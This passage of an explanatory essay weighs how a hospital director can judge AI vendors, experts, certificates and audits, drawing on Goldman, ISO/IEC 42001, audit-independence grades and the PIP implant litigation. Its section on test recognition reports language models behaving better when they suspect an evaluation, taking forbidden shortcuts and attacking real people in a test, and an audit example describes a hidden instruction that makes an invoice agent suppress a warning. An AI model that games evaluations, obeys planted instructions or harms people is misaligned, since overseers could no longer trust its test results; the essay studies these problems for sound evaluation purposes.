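| Computational reliabilism (Durán and Jongsma) | How it does on the signs of reliability, and what its limitations are |
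| Institutional explanation (Theunissen and Browning) | Also who built it and for whom, how it performs on real wards, and who will keep checking it |
| Explanation for shared decisions (Holm) | Also whether doctors can get an explanation of an output to discuss with the patient |
| Avoiding harmful dependence (Pozzi and colleagues) | Also whether staff can assess an alert when it goes off, and what they may do if they can't |

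None of these views requires her to follow the alarm's calculations. But an accuracy score alone would not satisfy part (a) of the tracing condition, which also covers the effects of using the system. Someone who knew only that the pneumonia network was accurate could have sent asthmatics home. Of the minimums in the table, the institutional explanation comes closest to meeting part (a), if it covers the hospital's own wards and the director has enough background to see what follows from it.

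## How can a non-expert judge which experts to trust?

The experts the medical director relies on may disagree. Suppose the vendor's chief scientist tells her that the alarm catches 80% of sepsis cases. A scientist at a rival company says the true figure is nearer 60%, and that the vendor got a higher one by testing the alarm on patients who were easy to diagnose. Both scientists have doctorates and sound sure of themselves.

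In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks whether a novice can have good reason to believe one of two disagreeing experts over the other while remaining a novice. An expert can judge a colleague by seeing how often they agree, but a novice has no opinions on the subject that she would trust. Goldman compares her to a juror who did not see the crime and hears two eyewitnesses contradict each other. The juror can still find out whether each witness was there and has good eyesight.

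Hardwig had called a layperson's trust in experts blind. Goldman replies that a novice can have reasons of her own for thinking that one expert's reasons are better than another's. He lists five sources of such evidence, which the director could apply to the 80% figure:

| Source of evidence | What she could ask for |
|---|---|
| The arguments on each side | The vendor's written answer to the rival's criticism, and the rival's reply |
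| Agreement among other experts | The names of others who have measured the alarm's accuracy, and whose data they used |
| Appraisal by other experts, including credentials | Who certified the alarm and against what criteria, and the testers' qualifications |
| Interests and biases | Who paid for each test, and what the testers stood to lose if the alarm did badly |
| Track record | How the alarm performed at other hospitals, compared with what the vendor had promised them |

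### Judging the arguments

Experts' arguments consist largely of what Goldman calls *esoteric* statements, whose truth a novice cannot judge. The director understands the claim that the test patients were easy to diagnose, but she cannot check it. She may still notice that one scientist rebuts every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman thinks this is some evidence that the first scientist has more expertise, because superior knowledge would explain the difference.

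Goldman admits that polish, rather than expertise, could explain why someone does well in a debate. Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts*, notes that a good coach would train an expert to reply confidently to every objection, even when the expert has no real answer. Grundmann, in a chapter called *Experts*, gives debating skill no substantial weight. Guerrero and Grundmann are probably right to discount it in vendors, who have good reason to prepare their staff for awkward questions.

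A non-expert may learn more from a missing answer than from a good one. *Disclosure or Marketing?* examines the factsheets vendors write about their AI products for public buyers, and its 2026 interview guide mentions that some vendors struggled with some of the questions. A director with no technical staff can't tell whether a vendor's answer about kidney patients is correct, but she can notice when there is no answer and ask whether anyone ever measured the product's performance on those patients.

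### How much a certificate should change her mind

The certifier that cleared the alarm is another expert, and its approval is stronger evidence the less often it approves unfit systems. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of such systems are fit for use, so the director starts out 70% confident that the alarm is. The certifier passes 95% of fit systems and 20% of unfit ones. Out of 1,000 systems, it will pass 665 of the 700 fit ones and 60 of the 300 unfit ones. So 665 of the 725 certified systems are fit, and her confidence should rise to about 92%.

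A laxer certifier might pass 70% of unfit systems. It would pass the same 665 fit systems along with 210 unfit ones, so only 76% of the 875 systems it certified would be fit, yet its certificates could look identical to the stricter certifier's.

The calculation applies Bayes' rule, which Goldman also uses. The director multiplies her starting odds that the system is fit by the probability that a fit system passes divided by the probability that an unfit one passes. For the strict certifier this ratio is 0.95/0.20, or 4.75. Her starting odds are 70 to 30, or about 2.33 to 1, so a pass raises them to about 11 to 1, which is the same 92%. For the lax certifier the ratio is about 1.36. A certifier that passed every system would have a ratio of 1, so its certificate would not change her odds.

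She is unlikely to know these rates, but she can ask how many systems the certifier has refused and how many of those it passed turned out to be faulty. Neither question requires technical knowledge. If the certifier has never refused a system, she should worry that it is closer to the lax certifier, whatever its reasons for passing unfit systems.

### When a second opinion adds nothing

Suppose a second certifier has also passed the alarm. If it is as good as the first and works independently, it will pass about 632 of the 665 fit systems and 12 of the 60 unfit systems that the first one passed. The director's confidence should rise from 92% to about 98%. But if the second certifier always copies the first, it will pass all 725, and her confidence should stay at 92%.

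Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand followers give a novice no more reason to believe the guru than she had already. The copying doesn't even have to be perfect. If the second certifier endorsed a random 80% of the first one's passes, it would endorse 532 fit systems and 48 unfit ones, which is still 92%. Goldman calls such a source a *non-discriminating reflector*. For its agreement to count, the following has to hold:

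P(second passes | first passed, system fit) > P(second passes | first passed, system unfit)

The second certifier can do this by running its own tests or by reading the first certifier's report critically. If it caught half of the unfit systems that the first had let through and still passed 95% of the fit ones, its approval would raise the director's confidence to about 95%.

Two certifiers with different owners can still lack independence if they rely on the same data. If both analyse patient data from the vendor, and the vendor left out patients with kidney failure, neither will discover that the alarm often misses sepsis in those patients. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice may presume experts are independent until she has reason to think otherwise. Goldman disagreed, because people in the same field often share influences. His caution seems wise for a new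 AI product, since the vendor may be the only source of data about it.

Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that non-independent agreement can sometimes add weight, and that Goldman's formal argument to the contrary depends on an illegitimate assumption. Such agreement could add weight if, for example, the director doesn't know the first certifier's error rates, which the calculation above takes as known. If the second certifier is a good judge of other certifiers, its decision to follow the first is then some evidence that the first is strict. This gives her more reason to trust the first test, but she still has only one test.

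### Credentials and consensus

Goldman regards degrees and accreditations as another form of agreement among experts, because established experts award them to people who have mastered what those experts consider fundamental. Guerrero separates four questions: whether someone is an expert, whether she is more of an expert than a rival, whether she is sincere, and whether this particular statement is likely to be true. Credentials help answer only the first and sometimes the second, so a vendor's scientist with an excellent doctorate may still leave out bad results.

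A novice can also mistake expertise in one field for expertise in a related one. A doctorate in machine learning is good evidence that someone can build a sepsis alarm, but much weaker evidence that they know how sepsis develops in patients who already have another illness.

Grundmann thinks the best guide is agreement among experts, but a layperson must first know who the experts are. He suggests treating membership of the scientific community as a sign of basic competence, unless there is evidence that science is working badly, and then following the consensus. This would help the director with a general question, such as whether early treatment of sepsis saves lives. It is less useful for choosing one company's alarm, which may be so new that only its makers and their rivals have an opinion about it.

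### When the expert gains from being believed

Goldman thinks a novice who has no other evidence should put more trust in an expert who has no stake in the answer. He cites a 1999 study by Mark Friedberg and colleagues of published research on new cancer drugs. Of the studies that nonprofit organisations sponsored, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those that drug companies sponsored. Companies may have chosen to study their more promising drugs, so the gap doesn't prove that their researchers were biased. But a favourable report is still less informative to a reader if nearly every report from that kind of sponsor is favourable.

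In the director's case, both scientists have something to gain. Guerrero calls situations like hers *strategic expertise* contexts, and defines them by four conditions:

- one party knows much less than the other, and both are aware of this;
- the difference is due to the other party's expertise;
- their interests do not fully match;
- the mismatch gives the less informed party at least some reason not to trust the expert completely.

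The expert need not be lying. Guerrero's examples include doctors and patients as well as manufacturers and customers.

Guerrero argues that in these contexts an expert's word alone does not justify belief. Many philosophers hold that people may accept what they are told unless they have a special reason for doubt, as when a stranger gives them directions. The director has such a reason before the vendor says anything. Guerrero also holds that she would not know that the alarm catches 80% of cases even if the vendor knew this and told her. Knowledge requires that a person could not easily have been wrong, and she would have believed a false figure just as readily. He concedes that her vendor's being a good source might be enough to satisfy some versions of this requirement, but he doubts that it would give her knowledge.

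Hardwig said that a layperson may refuse to defer to an expert with a stake in the answer. Guerrero goes further and argues that she should not simply defer to such an expert, but must look for evidence of the expert's honesty as well as competence. Warning signs include a history of picking out favourable data, refusing to disclose methods or avoiding outside review. The director could ask the vendor's other customers about these signs without any technical training. Asking the vendor to disclose its interests would help less, because she already knows that it wants to sell her an alarm.

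The buyer can also try to change what the vendor stands to gain. Guerrero describes Chinese airline officials who were responsible for protecting their airline's computers from the millennium bug and were on board a plane as 2000 began. A hospital could similarly make part of the price depend on how many sepsis cases the alarm catches in its first year. It would have to choose the target carefully, because a vendor paid only for catching cases could make the alarm so sensitive that it goes off all the time.

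Guerrero remarks that such arrangements remove the need to trust the expert's word rather than showing when to trust it. They also do little to help meet the tracing condition. With a generous refund clause, the director could sensibly spend the hospital's money on an alarm she knew nothing about, but she still would not know which patients it puts at risk.

The vendor's scientist is also advising her to buy the alarm. The philosopher Matthew Bennett distinguishes believing what an expert says from following an expert's recommendation, and argues that judging an expert's trustworthiness is different in each case. An engineer might be an excellent source on error rates but a poor adviser on whether the hospital should hire another night nurse instead.

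### The trouble with track records

Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence of expertise. A statement that only experts can judge today may later be something anyone can check. In 2001 ordinary people couldn't tell whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to look up and see. If someone repeatedly gets such predictions right, a novice can conclude, without learning any astronomy, that this person is an expert. A sepsis alarm seems well suited to this test, because its alerts are predictions and the patients' doctors soon find out who had sepsis.

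An expert's track record can be hard to interpret. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (Levy, 2024) gives the example of a mechanic who replaces a customer's brake pads. If the new pads work, the mechanic is evidently good at fitting them, but this is no evidence that the old ones needed replacing. Similarly, if a sepsis alarm goes off, a doctor gives antibiotics and the patient stays well, the alarm may have saved her, or she may never have been developing sepsis.

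A short record can also look good by luck. Suppose the rival is right and the alarm catches only 60% of cases. At a hospital that sees ten cases, the alarm has about a 5% chance of catching at least nine. If 20 such hospitals try it, the vendor can expect about one result that good, and may well advertise it. With 100 cases, a result of 90% or better would be practically impossible. The director should therefore ask for the results from every hospital that has used the alarm, including any that stopped using it, and for the number of cases behind each percentage.

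Huang's *Track Records* shows that luck can mislead a whole community even when everyone's record is complete and public. Huang simulated scientists estimating how often a biased coin lands heads. Each tossed the coin once a round and could see how accurate everyone else's past predictions had been. In one version, the scientists formed their beliefs only from their own tosses. In the other, they also moved towards the beliefs of those with the best records. The second group was less accurate on average, and its most trusted members were much less likely to be its most accurate.

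This happened because some scientists did well in the early rounds by chance and the others followed them. Soon everyone's beliefs were so similar that no one could tell good judges from bad by their records. The most effective remedy was for everyone to see 50 tosses before following anyone. Other models give more reason for hope, including the one in *The emergent basis of expert trust*, which describes how communities come to identify and trust experts without deferring blindly. Huang suggests that a similar model by Bruner and Holman gives better results partly because its members learn slowly whom to consult, and so are less likely to settle on an early mistake.

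Hospitals could easily fall into the same pattern as the coin-tossing scientists. If ten hospitals bought the alarm because an admired hospital had a good first three months with it, their purchases would add nothing to the evidence. The director would do better to wait for longer records if she can, although there would be no such records if every hospital waited.

### Should she stop trying?

Levy thinks philosophers should abandon the novice's problem. He accepts that people use criteria like Goldman's and that these are sensible, but he argues that such criteria only extend trust people already have. The director believes the certifier because she trusts the government that appointed it. Someone who trusted a bogus institute could check its certificates just as carefully and reach the wrong conclusion.

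To work out which of them had trusted the right experts, they would have to settle questions such as whether the certifiers are independent enough of one another. Levy thinks this takes expertise in the field. Experts are unreliable when they judge questions outside their field, which philosophers call *epistemic trespassing*. A novice who decides between rival experts does much the same thing with even less knowledge.

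Levy wants to change the environment in which people decide whom to trust. When towns grew and buyers no longer knew the sellers, societies developed regulations and trade associations that let strangers deal with each other. Levy wants similar arrangements to make genuine experts easier to distinguish from charlatans. On this view, a buyer with no technical staff needs a well-run certification system more than advice on how to question a salesman.

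Levy mostly discusses long-running public disputes, such as those over climate change and vaccines, where one side may work hard to imitate expertise. He grants that anyone can read some track records easily, but says that disputes with such records tend not to last, so records don't help with the disputes that persist. This is less discouraging for someone buying a new product, which may lack a readable record because nobody has collected one yet. Some of his hard questions have easier versions in a hospital. It may take a specialist to say whether climate scientists defer to each other too much, but anyone can ask a certifier whether it collected its own patient data.

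He is more persuasive about the certifier. If the certifier routinely passes bad systems and hides it, the director is unlikely to find out even by reading its certificate carefully, so she depends on someone else to supervise it.

But she can judge some things herself, because her doctors can usually tell within days whether a patient had sepsis. The hospital could run the alarm for a while without showing its alerts to the staff, then compare the alerts with the doctors' diagnoses. Alerts that nobody saw could not have changed what happened to the patients, which avoids the problem with the brake pads. The comparison would show whether 80% or 60% is closer to the truth on her own wards, without her having to decide which scientist is more credible.

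The main obstacle is the number of patients needed. If 20 in every 1,000 patients develop sepsis, the hospital needs 5,000 patients to see 100 cases. A large hospital could manage that, but a clinic that admits 500 patients a year would need ten years, so it will have to ask larger hospitals for their figures and trust that they are accurate.

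## What does a certificate or test report establish?

A clinic with too few patients to test the sepsis alarm has to rely on documents. Suppose the vendor sends the medical director a certificate with a respected logo on it. To find out what it tells her about the alarm, she needs the answers to six questions. For an invented certificate they might be:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What did the certifier assess? | The alarm's software, but not the laboratory system that sends it blood results |
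| Against which criteria? | The alarm must catch at least 75% of sepsis cases |
| On what evidence? | The vendor's records of 4,000 patients |
| Who did the assessing? | A private company that the vendor chose and paid |
| For which version and use? | Version 3.1, for adults on general wards |
| Until when? | For three years, or until the vendor changes the software |

This certificate supports only the claim that version 3.1 caught at least 75% of the sepsis cases among the adults in those records. It provides no evidence about children and little about version 3.2. A director who knows only that the alarm is certified knows very little about what it can do, so the six answers matter more than the certification logo for part (a) of the tracing condition.

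### Products, management systems and people

According to Freiberger and Buchmann's *Fairness Certification for Natural Language Processing and Large Language Models* (2024), the standard ISO/IEC 17000 defines certification as a third party's attestation about an "object of conformity assessment". The object can be a product, such as an alarm, but it can also be a company's way of working or a person's competence. Vendors may advertise all three simply as "certified".

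The best-known AI certificate is for meeting ISO/IEC 42001, which sets requirements for an *AI management system*, meaning the policies and procedures an organisation uses to handle the risks of its AI. According to the certifier DQS, an outside body audits the organisation in two stages, issues a certificate and then returns for periodic checks. A second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the competence and rigour of these outside bodies. ISO (2025) describes it as a supplement to its general rules for certifiers of management systems. Product certification falls under a different standard, ISO/IEC 17065.

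Accreditation bodies check the certifiers. BSI's *ISO/IEC 42001* page says, for example, that the British accreditation body UKAS has accredited BSI to issue these certificates. So UKAS checks BSI, BSI checks the vendor's procedures, and the vendor checks the alarm. Neither UKAS nor BSI needs to measure how often the alarm misses sepsis.

Two vendors could therefore hold the same certificate even if one's sepsis alarm catches 80% of cases and the other's catches 60%. Both might measure and record their error rates and put somebody in charge of complaints. ISO/IEC 42001 sets no minimum accuracy for sepsis alarms, and a certifier's own guide, ERM CVS's *ISO 42001 Certification Artificial Intelligence Management System*, states that certification does not guarantee specific performance. The certificate may not even cover the people who built the alarm, because the certified "organisation" can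 be a single department, as AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* explains.

The certificate is still of some use to the director. If a new blood analyser stops the alarm from working properly, a vendor with good procedures is more likely to notice and warn its customers. But she needs a separate source for the error rate.

Certificates for people are less common in AI. Freiberger and Buchmann interviewed 14 specialists about fairness, and three suggested certifying individuals rather than processes. Such a certificate would have the same limits as any other credential.

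### How independent was the check?

Test reports often describe the testers as "independent", as if testers either were or weren't. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose grading independence from 0 to 3 on three dimensions:

- *principal independence* depends on who controls and pays the auditor;
- *substrate independence* depends on whether the auditor's tools share components with the audited system, such as the underlying AI model, so that both would fail together;
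- *evidence independence* depends on who could have altered or invented the auditor's evidence without detection.

| Grade | Principal | Substrate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators review themselves | Same model, safeguards, tools and hosting | The system's own account |
| 1 | A second team under the same management | Different model version, but shared tools, safeguards or hosting | Logs that the provider controls |
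| 2 | An outside organisation that the audited company pays | Different model family, vendor and tools | Records that reveal later tampering |
| 3 | An auditor whom a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No shared AI component, and a separate route to the data | Records that also reveal fabrication at the source |

The audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three scores. An auditor appointed by a regulator would score 3 for principal independence, but the audit would get a 0 overall if she used the audited company's own AI model to check the system's account of itself.

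Ghanem and Al-Bander designed the scheme for AI agents, which act with little supervision, and think that a simple classifier needs only a conventional audit. A sepsis alarm is closer to a classifier, but a hospital might well use an agent like the one in their example, which matches invoices with orders and deliveries. Suppose a supplier hides an instruction in a note, and the instruction makes the agent suppress a warning. If the hospital's internal auditors check the agent's work with a second agent built on the same model, the instruction will probably work on the second agent too. This audit scores 1, 0 and 1, so its overall grade is 0. An audit by an outside firm using another vendor's model, a fixed set of matching rules and tamper-proof records would score 2, 3 and 3, for an overall grade of 2.

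Some arithmetic shows how much a shared weakness costs. If two reviewers each miss a fraction *p* of faults, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, then:

P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

If each reviewer misses 10% of faults (*p* = 10%), two reviewers both miss 1% when their errors are independent and 10% when their errors are perfectly correlated, in which case the second reviewer adds nothing. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were equivalent to only about two independent judges. That implies a correlation of about 0.44, at which the two reviewers would both miss about 5% of faults. This figure is only a rough guide for audits, because the judges in that study were rating text.

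Taking the lowest grade makes sense if someone is trying to obtain a good report dishonestly, since they would attack the weakest point. But as Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge, a 2 for principal independence isn't necessarily as strong as a 2 for evidence. The director would learn more from all three grades than from the lowest alone.

Even the top grade for evidence does not show that the evidence is complete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a program that checked web pages but stopped reading at about eight megabytes. Its record of a longer page could be authentic and still cover only the first part. They therefore want every important record to show whether the observation finished, which population it came from, and what the testers left out and why. Similarly, a tamper-proof file on the vendor's 4,000 patients could leave out everyone with kidney failure.

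*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) grades audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust. Its four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) are meant for companies whose systems are at most a year behind the most capable ones. AAL-1, the recommended baseline, is the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At AAL-2, the paper's near-term goal for the leading companies, the auditor sees more confidential material, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the whole company.

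AAL-3 and AAL-4 audits are not yet feasible. An auditor could rule out that the company had deceived her about something important only at AAL-4, the highest level. Anyone who relies on an audit of a leading AI company today therefore also relies partly on the company's honesty.

### From a pass to safe use

A test result is an average over the patients tested, so it may not hold at a hospital with a different mix of patients. Suppose the vendor tested the alarm on 1,000 sepsis cases, of which 100 also had kidney failure. It caught 40 of those 100 and 760 of the other 900, or 80% overall. In a hospital where half the sepsis patients have kidney failure, the same alarm would catch only about 62%. Software that reads text can have a similar problem. Freiberger and Buchmann note that language systems tend to do worse for marginalised groups because the data contain too few examples of how they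 use language.

The director can correct for this if the report gives results for each group, but she can't correct for a change in the software. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding may become misleading within days or weeks, and want findings to lapse automatically when their assumptions no longer hold. Evaluators usually test a fixed version of a model, but Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) points out that companies disclose little about how often they update their models. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that the pace of development and the cost of computing were also putting pressure on the researchers who evaluate the most capable models.

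The hospital can also invalidate a result. If nurses complain about false alerts and a technician raises the score at which the alarm goes off, the alarm will miss more cases even though the version number stays the same. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore ask auditors to record the settings in use along with the product's name and version.

Testers also tend to measure what is easy to count. Freiberger and Buchmann found that fairness audits mostly compare a system's outputs with mathematical definitions of fairness, and that a system that passes such an audit is not necessarily fair. For a sepsis alarm, it is easy to count the share of cases in which it went off. But the hospital is buying it for early warning, and that measure may count an alert as a success even if it comes an hour after the doctor has started antibiotics. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to choose their own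 measures instead of only confirming results on the company's. A deployer could at least ask who chose the measures.

### Models that recognise a test

The large language models behind chatbots and AI agents can sometimes tell a test from real use, unlike a sepsis alarm that turns blood results into a score. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests such models before their release, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that let people monitor them are weakening. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

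A model can consider that it might be in a test and still behave as it would anywhere else, so the 96% does not show that the test results were wrong. Readers also need to know how often this changed what the model did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of transcripts from Anthropic's own audit, the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

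A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can greatly change its behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave a closely related model, Claude Fable 5.2, a task that tempted it to cheat. The model took the forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The previous version's rate hardly changed, going from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers a single artificial task, but a customer who saw only the 7% figure would have greatly underestimated how often the model cheated without that sentence.

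Experts also disagree about how to interpret good results. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they detected the test.

Bad results are easier to interpret than good ones. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined a test in which a model tried to attack real people outside the exercise. In simulated repeats of the test, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were not real. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model thinks the setting is simulated. A deployer should therefore take a failed test seriously, but be more cautious about a pass unless the testers compared the model's behaviour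 with and without signs that it was being tested.

### Reading a real system card

Developers of large models publish their test results in a document called a *system card*. Suppose the hospital wants Claude Fable 5.2 to summarise patients' notes at shift changes, and the director reads Anthropic's November 2026 card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

She first has to work out which product each result describes. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that both are the same underlying model, but that Fable, which is available to everybody, has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. She can therefore learn a good deal about Fable's abilities from results for Mythos, but not how often Fable's safeguards would interfere with legitimate work, such as work on a dangerous infection, which could matter on a ward. *Behold Mythos!* reports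 Anthropic's warning that the safeguards on the earlier Fable 5 could inappropriately hinder its performance.

The criteria behind the card's main risk judgements concern large-scale dangers, such as whether the model would help someone make biological weapons. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the card, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the model has not reached Anthropic's higher threshold for biology, but complains that it is unclear what result would have crossed it. The judgement matters to the public, but the director cannot learn from it whether the model will leave a penicillin allergy out of a summary.

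The most useful evidence for her comes from an exercise in which experts used Mythos on difficult research tasks. Mowshowitz quotes the results. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants thought the task would have been impossible in the 16 hours available without the model. But Anthropic also reports "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", and found the model poor at judging the relative importance of technical details. A good handover summary requires that judgment. The tasks were very different from hers, but the finding still gives her a reason for caution.

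She should also check who did the testing. The card includes a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and results from AISI. Anthropic's tests of its own model can score at most 1 for principal independence, which caps their overall grade at 1. An AI judge scored the audit transcripts, and if that judge was also a Claude model, the substrate grade would be low too. She also can't assume that outsiders will test the next version. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*).

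A new version may soon replace the model that a report describes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 is dated 1 September, and Fable 5.2 replaced that model ten weeks later. The text of a card can also change. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 on 9 June and made the first corrections, most of them minor, two days later.

The card thus gives the director good reason to think that Fable can handle difficult technical material, and some reason to worry about its judgement. She cannot learn from it how often the model will leave something important out of summaries of her own patients' notes, which contain her staff's abbreviations, or whether a tired nurse would notice. She could estimate the omission rate by having doctors compare a random sample of summaries with the full notes. If they found no serious omission in 300 summaries, she could be about 95% confident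 that the true rate was below 1% for that version of the model on those wards.

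## How reliable are certifiers?

A lenient certifier's certificate may look like a strict one's, so the medical director needs some idea of how strict most certifiers are. AI certification is too new to have much of a record. But other industries have relied on outside checks for decades, and courts, economists and a congressional committee have closely examined some of the failures.

### Why a certifier would refuse a paying client

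Legal scholars call auditors, credit rating agencies and certifiers *gatekeepers*. Langenbucher (2026) explains in *AI Gatekeepers* that the theory of gatekeepers developed around financial markets. An auditor vouches for a company's accounts to investors who cannot check them. The company pays her, which gives her a reason to approve whatever it shows her. But she has many clients, and they hire her because investors trust her signature. If she approves one client's false accounts and investors find out, she may lose her other clients, whose combined fees far exceed that client's.

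The argument can be put as a simple inequality. A certifier does better by refusing a bad product if

*q* × *L* > *G*

where *G* is what it gains by passing the product, *q* is the chance that outsiders find out, and *L* is the business it would then lose. Some invented figures show how easily this can fail:

| Certifier's situation | *G* | *q* | *L* | Expected loss (*q* × *L*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
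| Established firm, minor client | €50,000 | 10% | €5 million | €500,000 |
| The client provides much of its income | €800,000 | 10% | €5 million | €500,000 |
| It also sells the client consulting | €600,000 | 10% | €5 million | €500,000 |
| Outsiders can rarely see a failure | €50,000 | 0.5% | €5 million | €25,000 |
| New firm with no reputation yet | €50,000 | 10% | €200,000 | €20,000 |

Only an established firm with a minor client has a financial reason to be strict. A firm's financial incentives can also differ from those of its staff. A partner whose career depends on one client may want to please that client's managers even if doing so would hurt the firm.

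Some scholars would therefore make gatekeepers pay for the harm whenever they approve something bad, even if they were careful. Critics reply that auditors have limited powers to investigate and could face claims too large to insure. Auditors who can't tell honest clients from fraudulent ones would also have to charge all of them for the risk. Langenbucher notes that neither the United States nor Germany made auditors strictly liable to investors, even after the accounting frauds at Enron and Wirecard. Congress instead barred auditors from selling some kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and put a committee of each company's board in charge of its auditors.

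### The PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold about a million substandard breast implants between 2001 and 2010, according to Implant Register's *Testing company to pay more than ten million euros* (2024). EU law required PIP to have its quality system and the implants' design approved by a *notified body*, an outside organisation that a member state designates to assess products. PIP chose the German company TÜV Rheinland, which certified the quality system in 1997 and renewed its approval three times. TÜV checked PIP 13 times between 1997 and 2010 and found no breach, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses PIP la Cour de cassation ordonne un nouveau procès*.

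In March 2010 French health inspectors discovered that many PIP implants did not contain Nusil, the medical silicone gel named in the approved file. PIP had been filling implants with a low-grade industrial silicone since October 2002. The industrial silicone could cause inflammation and the implants were at risk of rupturing early, so the health ministry advised women to have them removed. DW's *European court rules women have little chance of compensation* (2017) reported that about 300,000 women in 65 countries were affected. PIP went into liquidation within two weeks of the inspection. Euronews (2021) reported that its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, was sentenced to four years in prison.

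TÜV Rheinland points out that it never tested the implants. It certified the quality management system, as the rules prescribed. In *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023), the company adds that PIP gave TÜV's auditors extensive documents about the approved gel and systematically hid everything about the other gel. The criminal courts agreed that TÜV was a victim of the fraud.

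The auditors could still have noticed a discrepancy in PIP's purchasing records. The criminal investigation, whose findings were reviewed by France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation (2023), found that PIP bought no Nusil gel in 2004 yet made about 20,000 implants that were supposed to contain it, as many as in the previous three years together. PIP had deleted its purchases of industrial gel from the purchasing database but had not falsified the Nusil records. TÜV's auditors inspected the purchasing department from November 2004 onwards, and some told investigators that checking raw material supplies was one of the first steps in such an audit.

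TÜV argued that the comparison was harder than it sounds, because PIP bought many materials for several kinds of implant and might have been using up old stock. This could explain a year of low purchases, but it is less convincing for a year with no purchases and record production. The French judges also thought one unannounced visit would have exposed the fraud, since PIP's staff hid the industrial gel only when they heard an audit was coming. The auditors could also have asked the supplier how much gel it had delivered.

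### One certifier, two verdicts

A German woman sued TÜV for €40,000 after having her implants removed. In February 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in her case that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business records. But if there were signs that a device might break the rules, the body had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The court said these duties exist to protect patients, but left it to national law to decide when a patient could claim damages.

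Germany's Federal Court of Justice held a few months later that TÜV had done its duty and had been entitled to rely on PIP's documents. According to TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants* (2023), the last German claim failed in 2023, after more than 240 German decisions in the company's favour, and courts in Belgium, Italy and Spain also rejected claims. However, the Federal Court later accepted that patients might be able to sue a notified body in tort, depending on the facts.

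French courts took longer to decide. A commercial court in Toulon held TÜV liable in 2013, an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence cleared it in 2015, and the Cour de cassation overturned that judgment in 2018. In February 2021 the Aix court found against TÜV in a second group of cases. It accepted 13,456 women's claims and rejected those of 6,205 women whose papers did not show that they had received the certified model (Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence, *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon*, 2021).

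In May 2023 the Cour de cassation upheld the finding that TÜV had been at fault, but it sent the question of compensation to a court in Lyon because the Aix judges had contradicted themselves. They had blamed TÜV for implants sold from April 2001, but the discrepancy they said it should have noticed dated from 2004. A companion ruling dealt with a Paris court's decision to start TÜV's liability in September 2006, which was too late because there had been warning signs before then.

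The French litigation has since been mostly about which women can claim and how much. In January 2024 a court ordered TÜV to pay more than €10 million to 605 of 1,319 plaintiffs, most of them British, and TÜV's lawyer recommended an appeal. The Cour de cassation confirmed twice more that year that the certifier could be liable (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, 2025), and Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) still cites those rulings. The sums for each woman are modest. Cour d'appel de Paris (2021) set provisional payments of €3,000 to €6,000, and 13 women in a later case received an average of €16,555 (Reuters, *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims*, 2023).

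By 2009, TÜV, an established German company, had been checking the implant manufacturer PIP for 12 years. A surgeon who knew this would have seemed to have excellent grounds for trust. None of the courts found that TÜV had knowingly passed bad implants. Its auditors followed a procedure that relied on the manufacturer's documents, and they announced their visits, so PIP could deceive them for more than seven years. The EU has since required notified bodies to make unannounced visits.

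### Changing who pays the auditor

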